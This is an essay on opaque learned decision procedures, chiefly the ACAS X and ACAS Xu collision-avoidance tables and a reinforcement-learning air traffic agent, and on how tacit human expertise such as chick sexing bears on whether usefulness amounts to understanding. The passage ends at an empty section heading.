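# Opaque learned procedures: whether usefulness amounts to understanding, and what explanation high-stakes use requires

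## What is an opaque learned procedure, and what would it mean to understand it?

An opaque learned procedure is a rule for deciding what to do that a computer calculated from records or simulated cases. Even with full access to the rule, a competent person cannot follow or state how it gets from a situation to its advice. Physicists consider such rules for sorting particle collisions, doctors for diagnosing disease, and aviation authorities for keeping aircraft apart. Philosophers of science dispute whether success with such a rule amounts to understanding anything. Ethicists and regulators face the separate question of whether people should act on the rule when lives or livelihoods depend on the result.

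Suppose an airliner is climbing and another aircraft is flying level just above it, less than half a minute away. A voice in the cockpit calls "Climb, climb", and a display shows the vertical speed the pilot should reach. The advice is very probably right, although pilots are generally reluctant to climb towards traffic overhead, as Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson note in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (2013). It comes from ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), the planned successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that large airliners carry worldwide. Holland and colleagues tested both systems in millions of encounters simulated from a statistical model of nine months of American radar recordings. ACAS X reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision (a miss by less than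 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) to about 1.5 per cent of the risk with no system, and TCAS reduced it to 3.6 per cent.

A pilot asked why they should climb can point to the display. An engineer who can inspect the software can add that climbing had the lowest expected cost, the designers' term for the score the software computes for each available action. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports one such comparison from a talk by Michael Castle, an engineer who advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the project: issuing no alert scored 0.8 and levelling off scored 0.1, so the system advised levelling off. Neither the pilot nor the engineer has a reason ready beyond numbers like these.

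### The vocabulary

A procedure here is a rule that maps situations to actions or advice, which engineers often call a policy. People wrote the TCAS procedure as a long series of if-then statements, while the ACAS X procedure is a table of numbers. According to the magazine Aerospace America, the table covers some 4.5 million situations, each defined by five quantities: the vertical distance between the aircraft, the climb or descent rate of the pilot's own aircraft, that of the other aircraft, the time left until no horizontal distance remains between them, and the advice already in force.

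A computer calculated those entries in advance from a mathematical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, together with a cost function, which assigns a number to how bad each outcome is. In Castle's illustration, a near collision weighs a hundred times as much as an alert. This is learning in simulation, because the computer finds the rule by working through imagined cases and their scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a computer simulation, in the narrowest sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. ACAS X is a borderline case of a "learned" procedure, since its table comes from a direct calculation over the model, whereas a neural network (a large web of simple numerical units) adjusts its internal weights over many examples. But in both cases the trouble arises because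 nobody wrote the rule.

"Model" has two easily confused uses in this literature. The airspace model behind ACAS X is a simplified description of aircraft and pilots, which may or may not be accurate. In machine learning, people also use "model" for what training produces, even when nothing in it represents a recognisable physical quantity. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds that "opacity" is used in a similarly loose way. Writers apply it to either the computation or the model, and use it to mean either a property of the system or the difficulty of the person trying to understand it.

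An explanation answers a why-question by identifying what the outcome depended on. When a system advises climbing, the answer "because climbing had the lowest score" is true but explains very little, because any other advice the system might have chosen would also have had the lowest score.

Reliability is how often a procedure gives correct or good results under stated conditions. A reliability figure means little unless we know both what counts as a good result and what the conditions were. TCAS is very good at preventing collisions, but much less good at avoiding alerts when nothing is wrong, since more than 80 per cent of its alerts in the American records came during normal operations. Reliability also varies with conditions. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found that an earlier version of ACAS X cut the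 overall alert rate by 40 per cent against TCAS, but issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, which the designers had not explicitly modelled.

### What there is to understand

Someone who wants to understand what happened in the cockpit might want to understand the procedure as a whole, including how the table's advice varies across all the situations it covers. They might instead want to understand the part of the world the procedure deals with, which here means how encounters between aircraft unfold and what makes some of them dangerous. Or they might want to understand the single recommendation to climb in this particular situation.

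Success with one of these does not guarantee success with the others. For example, someone may understand a single recommendation without understanding the whole procedure. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of science, points out that a person may be able to trace a few easy paths through a program whose general behaviour no one can understand. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks whether a model would count as transparent if the only traceable path were the one that immediately produced an error message, and it plainly would not.

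Explaining how a model reached its prediction is also different from explaining the phenomenon it predicts, a distinction that Buijsman and Durán (2024) discuss in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. Even a very simple procedure can leave the phenomenon unexplained. Creel's example is Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, which suggests that a strong economy returns the party in power. Anyone can state and apply that rule. Later researchers found the correlation fairly robust but did not accept it as a satisfying theory, because it did not show what connects growth to votes. Creel counts this as a remaining opacity in the model, but it seems clearer to say that we understand the procedure and not yet the phenomenon.

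The pilot can know *that* a piece of advice is right from the test record, and know *how to use* it, which means bringing the vertical speed into the green band on the display and keeping it out of the red. Neither is enough to understand *why* the advice is right. For that, the pilot must grasp what the outcome depends on, well enough to say what would have happened if things had been different. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) adopts a view of this kind as a working hypothesis: models give understanding when they capture real dependences in their subject.

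By that standard the engineers have some reasons. Kochenderfer and colleagues drew charts of the best action in a highly simplified version of the collision problem. In one chart the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute towards a level intruder. At 200 feet below the intruder and 20 seconds from a possible collision, the best action is to descend. Yet in some positions below the intruder the best action is to climb, because too little time remains to descend and pass underneath. A pilot who knows this can say how more time would have changed the advice, and so partly understands why it was right. Another chart contains a notch where the system holds back an alert although the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. The notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, but there is a good reason for it. A short wait may reveal which aircraft will end up higher,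 and the system may later have to reverse an early guess.

Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that these charts do not accurately reflect the behaviour of ACAS X. The real table has more dimensions, and the real system uses it with an uncertain estimate of where the aircraft are. So a reason that holds in the simplified problem is a good hypothesis about the full table, but someone would have to check it for the particular case. ACAS X is therefore partly opaque, though probably less so than a large neural network.

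### Humphreys on epistemic opacity

Most of this literature starts from a definition that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of them.

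Opacity on this definition is relative to a person. The pilot, at the moment of the alert, knows almost none of the relevant elements. An engineer given a month can learn the cost function, the assumptions about pilot response and the stored score for every action. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as relevant, which Humphreys says varies with the kind of process. He observes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to include. The engineer can know all the relevant elements of ACAS X if they are its design choices, but not if they include every calculation behind the score for climbing. Each score averages over the scores for one second later, those average over the scores for the second after that, and the model may need as many as 10 million states. If all these calculations count as relevant, ACAS X is essentially opaque to any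 human being, and so is much ordinary scientific computing.

Humphreys attributes opacity partly to speed, because simulations run too fast, and are too complex, for people to reproduce. Creel disagrees, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch but can be examined afterwards. A program's size is a more plausible explanation, because checking every step might take longer than a lifetime. Creel's more important objection is that a person could check every step and still not see how the steps together produce the result. The cockpit system is an example. In flight, it only has to find the entries in the table, compare their scores and take the lowest. An engineer can follow all of these steps and still not know why climbing scored best.

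### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel treats transparency as the absence of opacity and divides it into three kinds. A system can have any one of them without the others.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. A learned procedure involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it. The engineers of ACAS X know the learning algorithm thoroughly. It is dynamic programming, a textbook method that works backwards from the moment of possible collision. For the resulting algorithm, they have the table, some charts, and a few partial generalisations, such as the one about passing underneath, but no compact statement of when the system will advise a climb.

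Hand-written procedures can fail here as well. Creel describes how climate modelers add local fixes that make a program work but have no principled justification, until nobody can say exactly what algorithm it implements. TCAS has a similar history. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report from the MIT laboratory where much of the work on ACAS X began, says TCAS's logic contains heuristic rules whose justification has been lost. Castle remarked that only a small set of people really understand it. Unlike the ACAS X table, TCAS has general steps that are easy to state, but a pilot who asked why it applied a particular threshold might also get no answer.

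*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. ACAS X is fairly transparent in this sense, because one part of the software estimates where the aircraft are, another looks up the scores, and a comparison picks the action. Without this knowledge, coding errors can go unnoticed. In one of Creel's examples, cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey programmed the same calculation with two standard software packages, compared the results, and discovered errors that their field had not known about. A similar error in ACAS X's lookup code could send a pilot the wrong way even if every number in the table were right. Creel argues that knowing how the parts are arranged helps much less with neural networks, because the parts are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. The same is true inside a table with millions of entries.

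*Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel mentions balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal. In the cockpit, run transparency means knowing what the sensors reported in the second before the alert and how the system interpreted it. The altitude transponders typical of small aircraft report only to the nearest 100 feet, so the system may have been using an altitude noticeably different from the true one. An investigator who wants to know why the system advised this pilot to climb needs the recordings from that flight, even if she knows the table well.

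### Secrecy and lack of training

People also call a system opaque when a company or state deliberately keeps it secret, or when they lack the technical education to read it. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), which discusses systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes these two kinds of opacity from a third that arises from machine-learning algorithms themselves. Creel sets the first two aside and deals only with opacity that troubles skilled people who have access to the system.

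A rough test for why something is opaque is to ask what would make it clear. A lender who hides a simple points formula could end the borrower's confusion by publishing it, and a pilot who cannot interpret the cockpit display needs training. Neither publication nor training would do much to clarify the ACAS X table. Its designers intended authorities to standardise it, certify it and give it to every manufacturer, so secrecy is not the obstacle, and some specialists with decades in the field find parts of its behaviour surprising.

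### Two questions

Whether anyone understands a procedure is a separate question from whether its use is justified, given what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Humphreys notes that a version of this distinction arose earlier for scientific instruments, where philosophers have long asked whether a user must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate.

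A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" from her collision-avoidance system can be justified in obeying without understanding the advice. She cannot say why the system's table favours climbing, and nobody can explain it in the perhaps 15 to 35 seconds she has. Her alternatives are to guess or to follow a controller on the ground. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a crew followed their controller's instruction to descend when TCAS had advised them to climb. They struck an aircraft whose crew was obeying TCAS, and 71 people died. Given the test record of the pilot's system, most people would say she is right to climb.

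The reverse case arises with the risk scores that courts use in setting bail and sentencing, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Creel notes that such scores often draw on the number of prior arrests. The simplest version would give one point per arrest, and everybody in the courtroom could work it out on paper. But where police arrest members of one racial group more often than another for the same conduct, two defendants of different races with identical histories of offending can get different scores. A judge can understand this procedure completely and still not be justified in lengthening a sentence because of it. She would not find the fault by studying the formula, because it lies in how the arrests came to be on record.

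## How does learning in simulation produce advice without statable reasons?

Nobody wrote the advice in the ACAS X table, so whatever reasons it has must come from the calculation that filled the table in. Engineers set up that calculation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly and chance affects the results. The description lists the possible situations, called states, and the actions available in each. A state might be "400 feet below the intruder, climbing, 20 seconds to go", and the actions might be to stay silent, advise a climb or advise a descent. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after each action. The last part of the description is the cost function.

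"Markov" means that the chance of what comes next depends only on the present state and action. Anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the present state. The ACAS X table therefore takes account of the advice already in force, because a pilot who heard "Climb" three seconds ago is about to move differently from one who heard nothing.

The aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of the costs of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

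### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 100 and an alert a penalty of 1, and that the system has two chances to alert, one now and one a little later. The computer evaluates the later chance first. If the conflict still exists by then, not alerting leaves a 50 per cent chance of collision, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × 100 = 50. Alerting adds a penalty of 1 and leaves a 10 per cent chance of collision, so the expected penalty is 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. The computer stores "alert" as the advice for that state and 11 as the expected penalty for reaching it.

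Then it works back to the present. Alerting now costs 1 and leaves a 1 per cent risk, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2. If the system waits, the conflict resolves itself 80 per cent of the time and costs nothing. The other 20 per cent of the time, the aircraft reach the state with the stored cost of 11. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, which is higher than the cost of alerting, so the advice is to alert.

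If the conflict resolves itself 85 per cent of the time, waiting costs 0.15 × 11 = 1.65, and the advice changes to waiting. The change happens just below 82 per cent. The advice can also change when nothing about the aircraft is different. If the designers had set the cost of an alert at 1.5, alerting now would cost 2.5 and waiting 2.3, so the system would wait even in the 80 per cent case.

In a problem this small, a person can still turn the sums into a reason, namely that the conflict is not likely enough to go away by itself. But once the computer has stored a number, it no longer uses the information that produced it. The stored 11 came from one alert and a 10 per cent risk of collision. Eleven certain alerts with no risk of collision would also have produced 11, and the earlier comparison would have had the same result.

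### The Bellman equation and dynamic programming

At both moments in the example, the computer applied the same rule. Engineers call it the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who worked on such problems in the 1950s:

$$J^*(s)=\min_a\left[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,J^*(s')\right]$$

Here $J^*(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ onwards. For each action $a$, the computer takes the immediate cost $c(s,a)$ and adds $J^*(s')$ for every state $s'$ that could follow, weighted by that state's probability. The smallest total is $J^*(s)$, and the computer advises the action that gives it.

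The equation defines the cost of one state in terms of the costs of others, so the computer needs a starting point. Dynamic programming starts with the final states, whose costs don't depend on any later ones. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, the 2010 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, demonstrates the method on a simplified head-on encounter. A state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, the seconds until they meet, their two vertical speeds, and the status of any advice. The first four quantities take 21 values each and the last takes 11, which makes 2.14 million states. The model pilot always responds after exactly five seconds, and the intruder's vertical speed drifts at random.

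The computer first fills the table with zeros. On its first pass, it gives a penalty of 1 to every state in which no time remains and the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically. On the second pass, it scores the states with one second left, using the values of the states that could follow them. The third pass scores the states with two seconds left, and so on up to twenty. When a possible next state falls between two points on the grid, the computer takes a weighted average of the neighbouring entries. The calculation takes a few seconds on a desktop computer. The engineers also had to choose the penalty for an alert. For their charts they set it at a tenth of the penalty for a conflict, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

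In the last few seconds before two aircraft at nearly the same height meet, when most people would expect an alarm, the finished table advises nothing. The engineers traced this to the model pilot's five-second delay. The pilot cannot respond in time, so an alert adds a penalty and prevents nothing. If the model allowed some chance of an immediate response, the alerts might continue until the moment of closest approach. The engineers found this reason by drawing a chart, noticing something odd and going back to their assumptions. They could not have found it in the table's entries, which are just numbers. Because the reason concerns the model pilot, whether it justifies silence in a real cockpit depends on how real pilots behave.

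In flight, ACAS X averages once more. Because sensors are imperfect, it works with a weighted set of possible states, averages each action's scores over the whole set, and picks the action with the lowest average. Suppose the sensor readings fit two situations equally well, one in which the conflict has an 80 per cent chance of resolving itself and one in which it has an 85 per cent chance. Waiting has an average score of 1.925 and alerting has a score of 2, so the system waits, although it should have alerted in one of the two situations. An investigator cannot determine which situation the advice was meant for, because the software used both in its calculation and never selected one.

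### What the old rules offered

TCAS produces its advice through steps that a person can state. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the aircraft will come too close within a threshold time. If so, it calculates the vertical separation that a climb and a descent would each achieve, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It favours the direction that keeps the aircraft from crossing altitudes, provided that this gives a minimum separation. If that rule does not decide the direction and both options give equal separation, TCAS always chooses the descent. It then selects the mildest advice in the chosen direction that is still sufficient.

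Nobody remembers the justification for some of these rules, partly because of how engineers developed them. According to the 2010 report, they ran the logic on many simulated encounters, looked at the ones that went badly, changed the logic by hand and ran the simulations again. Several organisations did this over several decades, so a rule that someone added to fix one bad encounter can easily still be in use after everyone has forgotten the encounter.

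The rules also interfered with each other, and one recent repair had unexpected effects on other parts of the logic. According to Holland and colleagues, TCAS Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

The Lincoln Laboratory engineers proposed that people write down the model and the costs and let a computer work out the logic. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* warned that a table of values would give little insight into how the system made a decision, and that an engineer might not be able to understand the logic directly. Confidence in the logic would have to rest on the soundness of the method that generated it.

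The developers of ACAS X also considered a compromise in which the computer would find the best policy and engineers would use it as a guide while writing traditional rules. An engineer could read these rules, and the authorities already had experience certifying rules of this kind. But the rules would perform less well than the table ACAS X uses, and writing them would lengthen development.

### Nine rounds of changing the costs

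If the designers' intentions enter through the costs, a lot depends on getting them right. Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months adjusting them over nine versions of the logic. For each version, they set the costs, had the computer calculate a new table, and compared it with TCAS in millions of simulated encounters and in replays of more than 100,000 encounters that monitoring equipment had recorded around busy American airports. Then they looked for bad behaviour and changed the costs again.

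All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but the first behaved in ways that no crew would accept. During encounters, it reversed its advice from "climb" to "descend", or vice versa, nearly five times as often as TCAS did. In one case it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. It also told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54 per cent more often than TCAS did.

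The computer had solved the problem it was given, but the first set of penalties did not adequately reflect how pilots respond to advice. Pilots find reversals confusing and tend to think that advice to move towards another aircraft must be a mistake. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. It also adjusted the logic to reserve crossings for aircraft closing fast vertically. The final version produced about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS and 53 per cent fewer crossings.

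Reducing disruptive alerts, which make a pilot climb or descend when she had not planned to, required a different change. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive ones. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added another that depended on the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. The last version gave 28 per cent fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

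This last version cut the risk of a near mid-air collision to 1.48 per cent of the unaided risk, against 3.60 per cent for TCAS. Part of the remaining risk comes from near collisions that the system itself causes by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. This part fell from 1.62 to 0.81 per cent.

The reduction in total alerts is less certain, because the paper gives 59 per cent in its abstract and summary table but 50 per cent in its text. The higher figure fits the rest of the data better. Alerts fell by 62 per cent for major airlines, 64 per cent for regional airlines and 52 per cent for business jets. If those groups make up the whole sample, the overall reduction cannot be as low as 50 per cent.

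The cost function lets engineers explain some of the system's behavior. For example, the team ruled out having ACAS X reverse its advice twice in one encounter because pilots would find it confusing. It is much harder to say how that decision affected a particular entry in the table. Raising the cost of a reversal changes the score of every action that might lead to one, including a first alert many seconds earlier, and nobody can work out by hand which entries will then give different advice. The team had to recalculate the table and run the encounters again, which is largely why there were nine rounds.

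When team members judged individual reversals, they used a rule anyone can understand. A reversal was acceptable only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first alert and created an unsafe chase. Otherwise, the system should have given better advice in the first place. The table doesn't contain this rule. It contains only the costs' effects on its scores, and people used the rule to decide whether those effects were good enough.

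### Replacing the table with a neural network

Each entry in a table can at least be read as the expected cost of a given action in a given situation, but the individual weights in a neural network have no such definite meaning.

Engineers have had a practical reason to use a neural network, which can approximate the table of scores with far fewer numbers. ACAS Xu, a variant for unmanned aircraft, advises left and right turns and must account for distance, angles and both aircraft's speeds. Its table covers 120 million states with five actions each, or 600 million numbers, even after engineers shrank the original by a factor of 180. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores. The network takes the seven quantities that describe a state, passes them through six layers of simple units, and produces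 five scores. It has about 600,000 adjustable numbers, a thousandth as many as the table.

A network can copy the table's scores closely and still give different advice, because in many states the best and second-best actions have nearly the same score and a tiny error can reverse their order. A network trained just to minimise its average squared error reproduced the table's turning advice only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. The team then penalised errors more heavily during training when they made the best action look worse than it was or another action look better, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94 per cent. Over all states, most of which call for no turn, the network's first choice differed from the table's in 2.07 per cent, or about 2.5 million states.

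Despite those 2.5 million disagreements, the network did better than the table it had copied across 1.5 million simulated encounters, with about 18 per cent fewer near collisions and slightly fewer alerts and reversals. Julian and colleagues think this may be because the network's scores change smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps from one point to the next. In one encounter, the network advised a left turn slightly sooner than the table did, which was enough for the aircraft to pass safely. They caution that their encounters were mostly near misses, so the drop in alerts may not hold in ordinary traffic, and that certifying a neural network raises significant concerns.

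When the table advises a turn, an engineer can, at least in principle, trace the score back through the Bellman equation. No such derivation exists when the network's advice differs from the table's. The difference arises because the network is an imperfect copy of the table, and its imperfections happened to help more often than they hurt.

### Learning by trial in a simulator

Dynamic programming requires someone to supply the transition probabilities, and it calculates a score for every state on the grid. In reinforcement learning, the computer instead tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward or penalty after each, and gradually favours the actions that work out well. The Lincoln Laboratory engineers mentioned this option in 2010 but doubted that a system that keeps changing with experience would suit a safety-critical job that needs standards and certification. They noted that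 engineers could instead train a policy in advance and then freeze it.

Project Bluebird applies learning in simulation to air traffic control. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs Britain's en-route air traffic control. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's simulator, BluebirdDT, which is a digital copy of the airspace managed by controllers at the London centre. The simulator draws on records of more than 20 million flights, and its aircraft vary in how they climb, descend and respond, as real ones do. It can run up to 200 times faster than real time, which matters because reinforcement learning takes many thousands of simulated hours.

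*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes using this platform to train an agent, a program that chooses instructions for aircraft. The agent learned in an invented piece of airspace with one or two aircraft at a time, not on London's traffic. In the two-aircraft version with collision avoidance, it receives ten numbers every six seconds, such as how far each aircraft is from its route and how far apart the two are. It can do nothing, or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right.

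The designers expressed what they wanted as rewards and penalties. The agent loses points when an aircraft strays from its route, when the two aircraft are on course to come within about five nautical miles of each other, and when it gives an instruction too soon after the last one. It earns a bonus for getting the aircraft to their exits. To balance these aims, the team tried different weights and settled on 2 for separation, 1 for staying on the route and 0.3 for avoiding frequent instructions.

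Training uses two small neural networks. The policy network gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. The computer runs half-hour episodes and compares the actual reward with the critic's prediction. It then makes actions that did better than predicted a little more likely, and those that did worse a little less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps training stable. The agent practised navigation for 2 million steps, then navigation with collision avoidance for another 30 million. At six seconds a step, the total is about six years of simulated traffic.

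Some of the learned behavior has a clear explanation. A version with no penalty for frequent instructions gave an average of 113 per episode and kept swinging the aircraft left and right. With the penalty, the average fell to 14.5, and the instructions came in bursts. The penalty fades over the minute after each instruction, so the way to make a large turn with the least penalty is to give the instructions for all its smaller turns together and then wait.

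A real controller would give one instruction for such a turn, so the team added a step at the end. The software in effect holds the aircraft still and repeatedly queries the policy network until it selects a different action. Seven consecutive outputs of "turn right 10 degrees" become the single instruction "turn right 70 degrees". A controller might reasonably ask why 70 degrees and not 60, but the only recorded answer would be that the network selected a right turn seven times and then selected something else.

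The policy network has only about 5,000 adjustable numbers, so size alone doesn't explain why it is hard to state reasons for its advice. No single number represents anything like the expected cost of climbing, and the network doesn't store a cost for each action that an engineer could compare. The critic's estimate is for the situation as a whole. The advice is also less certain to be the best available, because reinforcement learning finds a policy that worked well in the situations that came up in training, while dynamic programming finds the lowest expected cost for its model, apart from errors due to the grid.

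The agent is still far from operational use. In 100 test runs with collision avoidance, it let the aircraft get too close once and gave an average of 81 instructions per run. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study about the project, describes a hypothetical future trial in which the agent advises a human controller. The study notes that the reason for a turn that looks too sharp may be how the designers weighted route-keeping against separation, rather than the traffic at that moment.

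According to the case study, the agent also passed an assessment based on the course for trainee controllers. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe that assessment in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, but they tested two other agents. One of them, Hawk, follows a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews and training materials. If Hawk orders a turn, a developer can point to the branch that led to it, and probably to the controllers' advice behind that branch.

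### What people can still say about the advice

The designers of a learned procedure like these can state its goal, because they wrote the costs or rewards. They can also describe the model of the world, including details such as a pilot who takes five seconds to respond, and explain the whole training method. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* places the rationale for the logic in this specification of how the table was produced. That seems right for general patterns of behaviour. The silence just before a collision, the ban on second reversals and the bursts of turns can all be explained this way.

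The rule in the worked example was to alert if the chance of the conflict resolving itself was below about 82 per cent. Even if every figure could vary, the rule would still fit on one line, as a comparison between two short sums, because the example had only two decision points. A third would replace the fixed 11 with another comparison covering everything that could follow, and each extra second adds another round of replacements. A complete rule still exists for a decision twenty seconds ahead, but it is the whole calculation written out, and no one could use it as a reason.

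An engineer can still test the table on a single case. She can move the intruder 100 feet higher, look up the scores again and see whether the advice changes. If it does, she has learned something about what the advice depended on, which is part of understanding why it was given. She can repeat the test as often as she likes, and charts can show her the advice for many cases at once, varying two quantities while holding the others fixed. But she often can't predict what the advice will be in the next case she tries.

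## Can experts use a procedure well without being able to say why it works?

People did things well without being able to state their reasons long before computers gave them advice. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. A wit may know how to make good jokes without being able to give a recipe for them. Ryle argued that acting intelligently does not require first thinking of a rule and then applying it. Thinking of a suitable rule is itself something people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of thinking, nobody could ever start.

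Ryle's argument shows that some skilled action must happen without consulting a rule first, but it leaves open whether anyone could state the rule. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave an example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars that way, so that the bicycle follows a curve and straightens up. For a given tilt, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule, though hardly any of them know it, and learning it would not help a beginner stay upright. Polanyi later summed up his view in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". Philosophers and psychologists call such knowledge tacit.

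### Control without answers

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, psychologists at Oxford, tested how far a skill and the ability to talk about it can come apart. In three experiments, Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control simulated systems on a computer and then answer written questions about how those systems worked. In the best-known task, the participant ran a sugar factory by choosing the number of workers each turn, aiming to keep output at a target. The computer calculated output from a rule that the participant never saw:

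$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $P_t$ is this turn's output in thousands of tons, $W_t$ is the workforce in hundreds, $P_{t-1}$ is the previous output and $e_t$ is a small random error. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons, the last output was 6,000 and the random error is zero. Hiring 900 workers gives 12,000 tons. Keeping 900 workers gives 6,000 tons on the next turn and 12,000 on the one after. A manager who holds the workforce steady therefore sees output swing for no obvious reason.

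Practice made people better at controlling the factory but not at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked. Those who controlled the factory best tended to give worse answers.

That last result may have an ordinary explanation. Participants who quickly reach the target and stay there see only a few combinations of workforce and output, while those who struggle see many more. If the questions cover all the combinations, the worse managers have more experience to draw on. Participants might also remember useful particulars, such as "800 workers was right after a low month", that a question about the general rule would miss. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses the difficulty of testing whether knowledge of this factory is explicit. The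 experiments are therefore good evidence that practice can improve control faster than it improves answers to a questionnaire, but weaker evidence that participants couldn't put any of what they knew into words.

### How much of a skill can people put into words?

Chick sexing is often cited as a skill that nobody can explain. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but the visible differences appear only after about a month. A professional sexer opens the vent of a day-old chick, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and sorts some 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, published on The Last Word on Nothing, quotes a sexer who recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there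 but I knew it was a cockerel".

Yet Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, put much of the visual part of the skill on a single sheet of paper. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 pictures. Comparing the circled areas, they saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. On the sheet, which took about a minute to read, they told novices where to look and that males look round like a ball while females look pointed or flat.

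Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chick sexing judged the 18 pictures, half of which showed males. Those who then read the sheet improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent correct, while those who tried again without it went from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures.

The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had ever seen pictures of chicks' genitals. They can vary the pressure on a live bird and watch the bump change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that with the types in their normal proportions, the novices would have scored about 90 per cent, which is too low for a hatchery. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them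 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 97 per cent of the time would have lost money. The professionals said they reached 95 per cent in two or three months and then spent years learning the rare types.

The pattern of mistakes suggests that the experts relied on shape to a considerable extent, and that the sheet didn't simply give the novices a different rule that also worked. The correlation between the novices' and the professionals' accuracy across the pictures rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made the bump look convex, and all five professionals called the chick a male. But the professionals also described matching each chick to one of many remembered types, and the rule about shape doesn't cover all of those.

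Carlson agreed with the rule when the researchers showed him sketches, but an expert's agreement is limited evidence of how he actually decides, because people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and explained their choice by qualities such as the knit. None mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

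Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often infer what would plausibly lead someone to make it, much as an onlooker would, rather than observe what caused it. Critics can reply that, in their stocking study, the last pair a shopper examined may really have seemed to have the finest knit, and that this impression caused the choice. The shopper's reason would then be incomplete rather than false. But it would still mislead anyone trying to predict what the shopper would have chosen if the researchers had rearranged the pairs. A similar doubt applies to experts who explain their own skill and to language models that write out reasons for an answer.

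### Improvement that nobody understands

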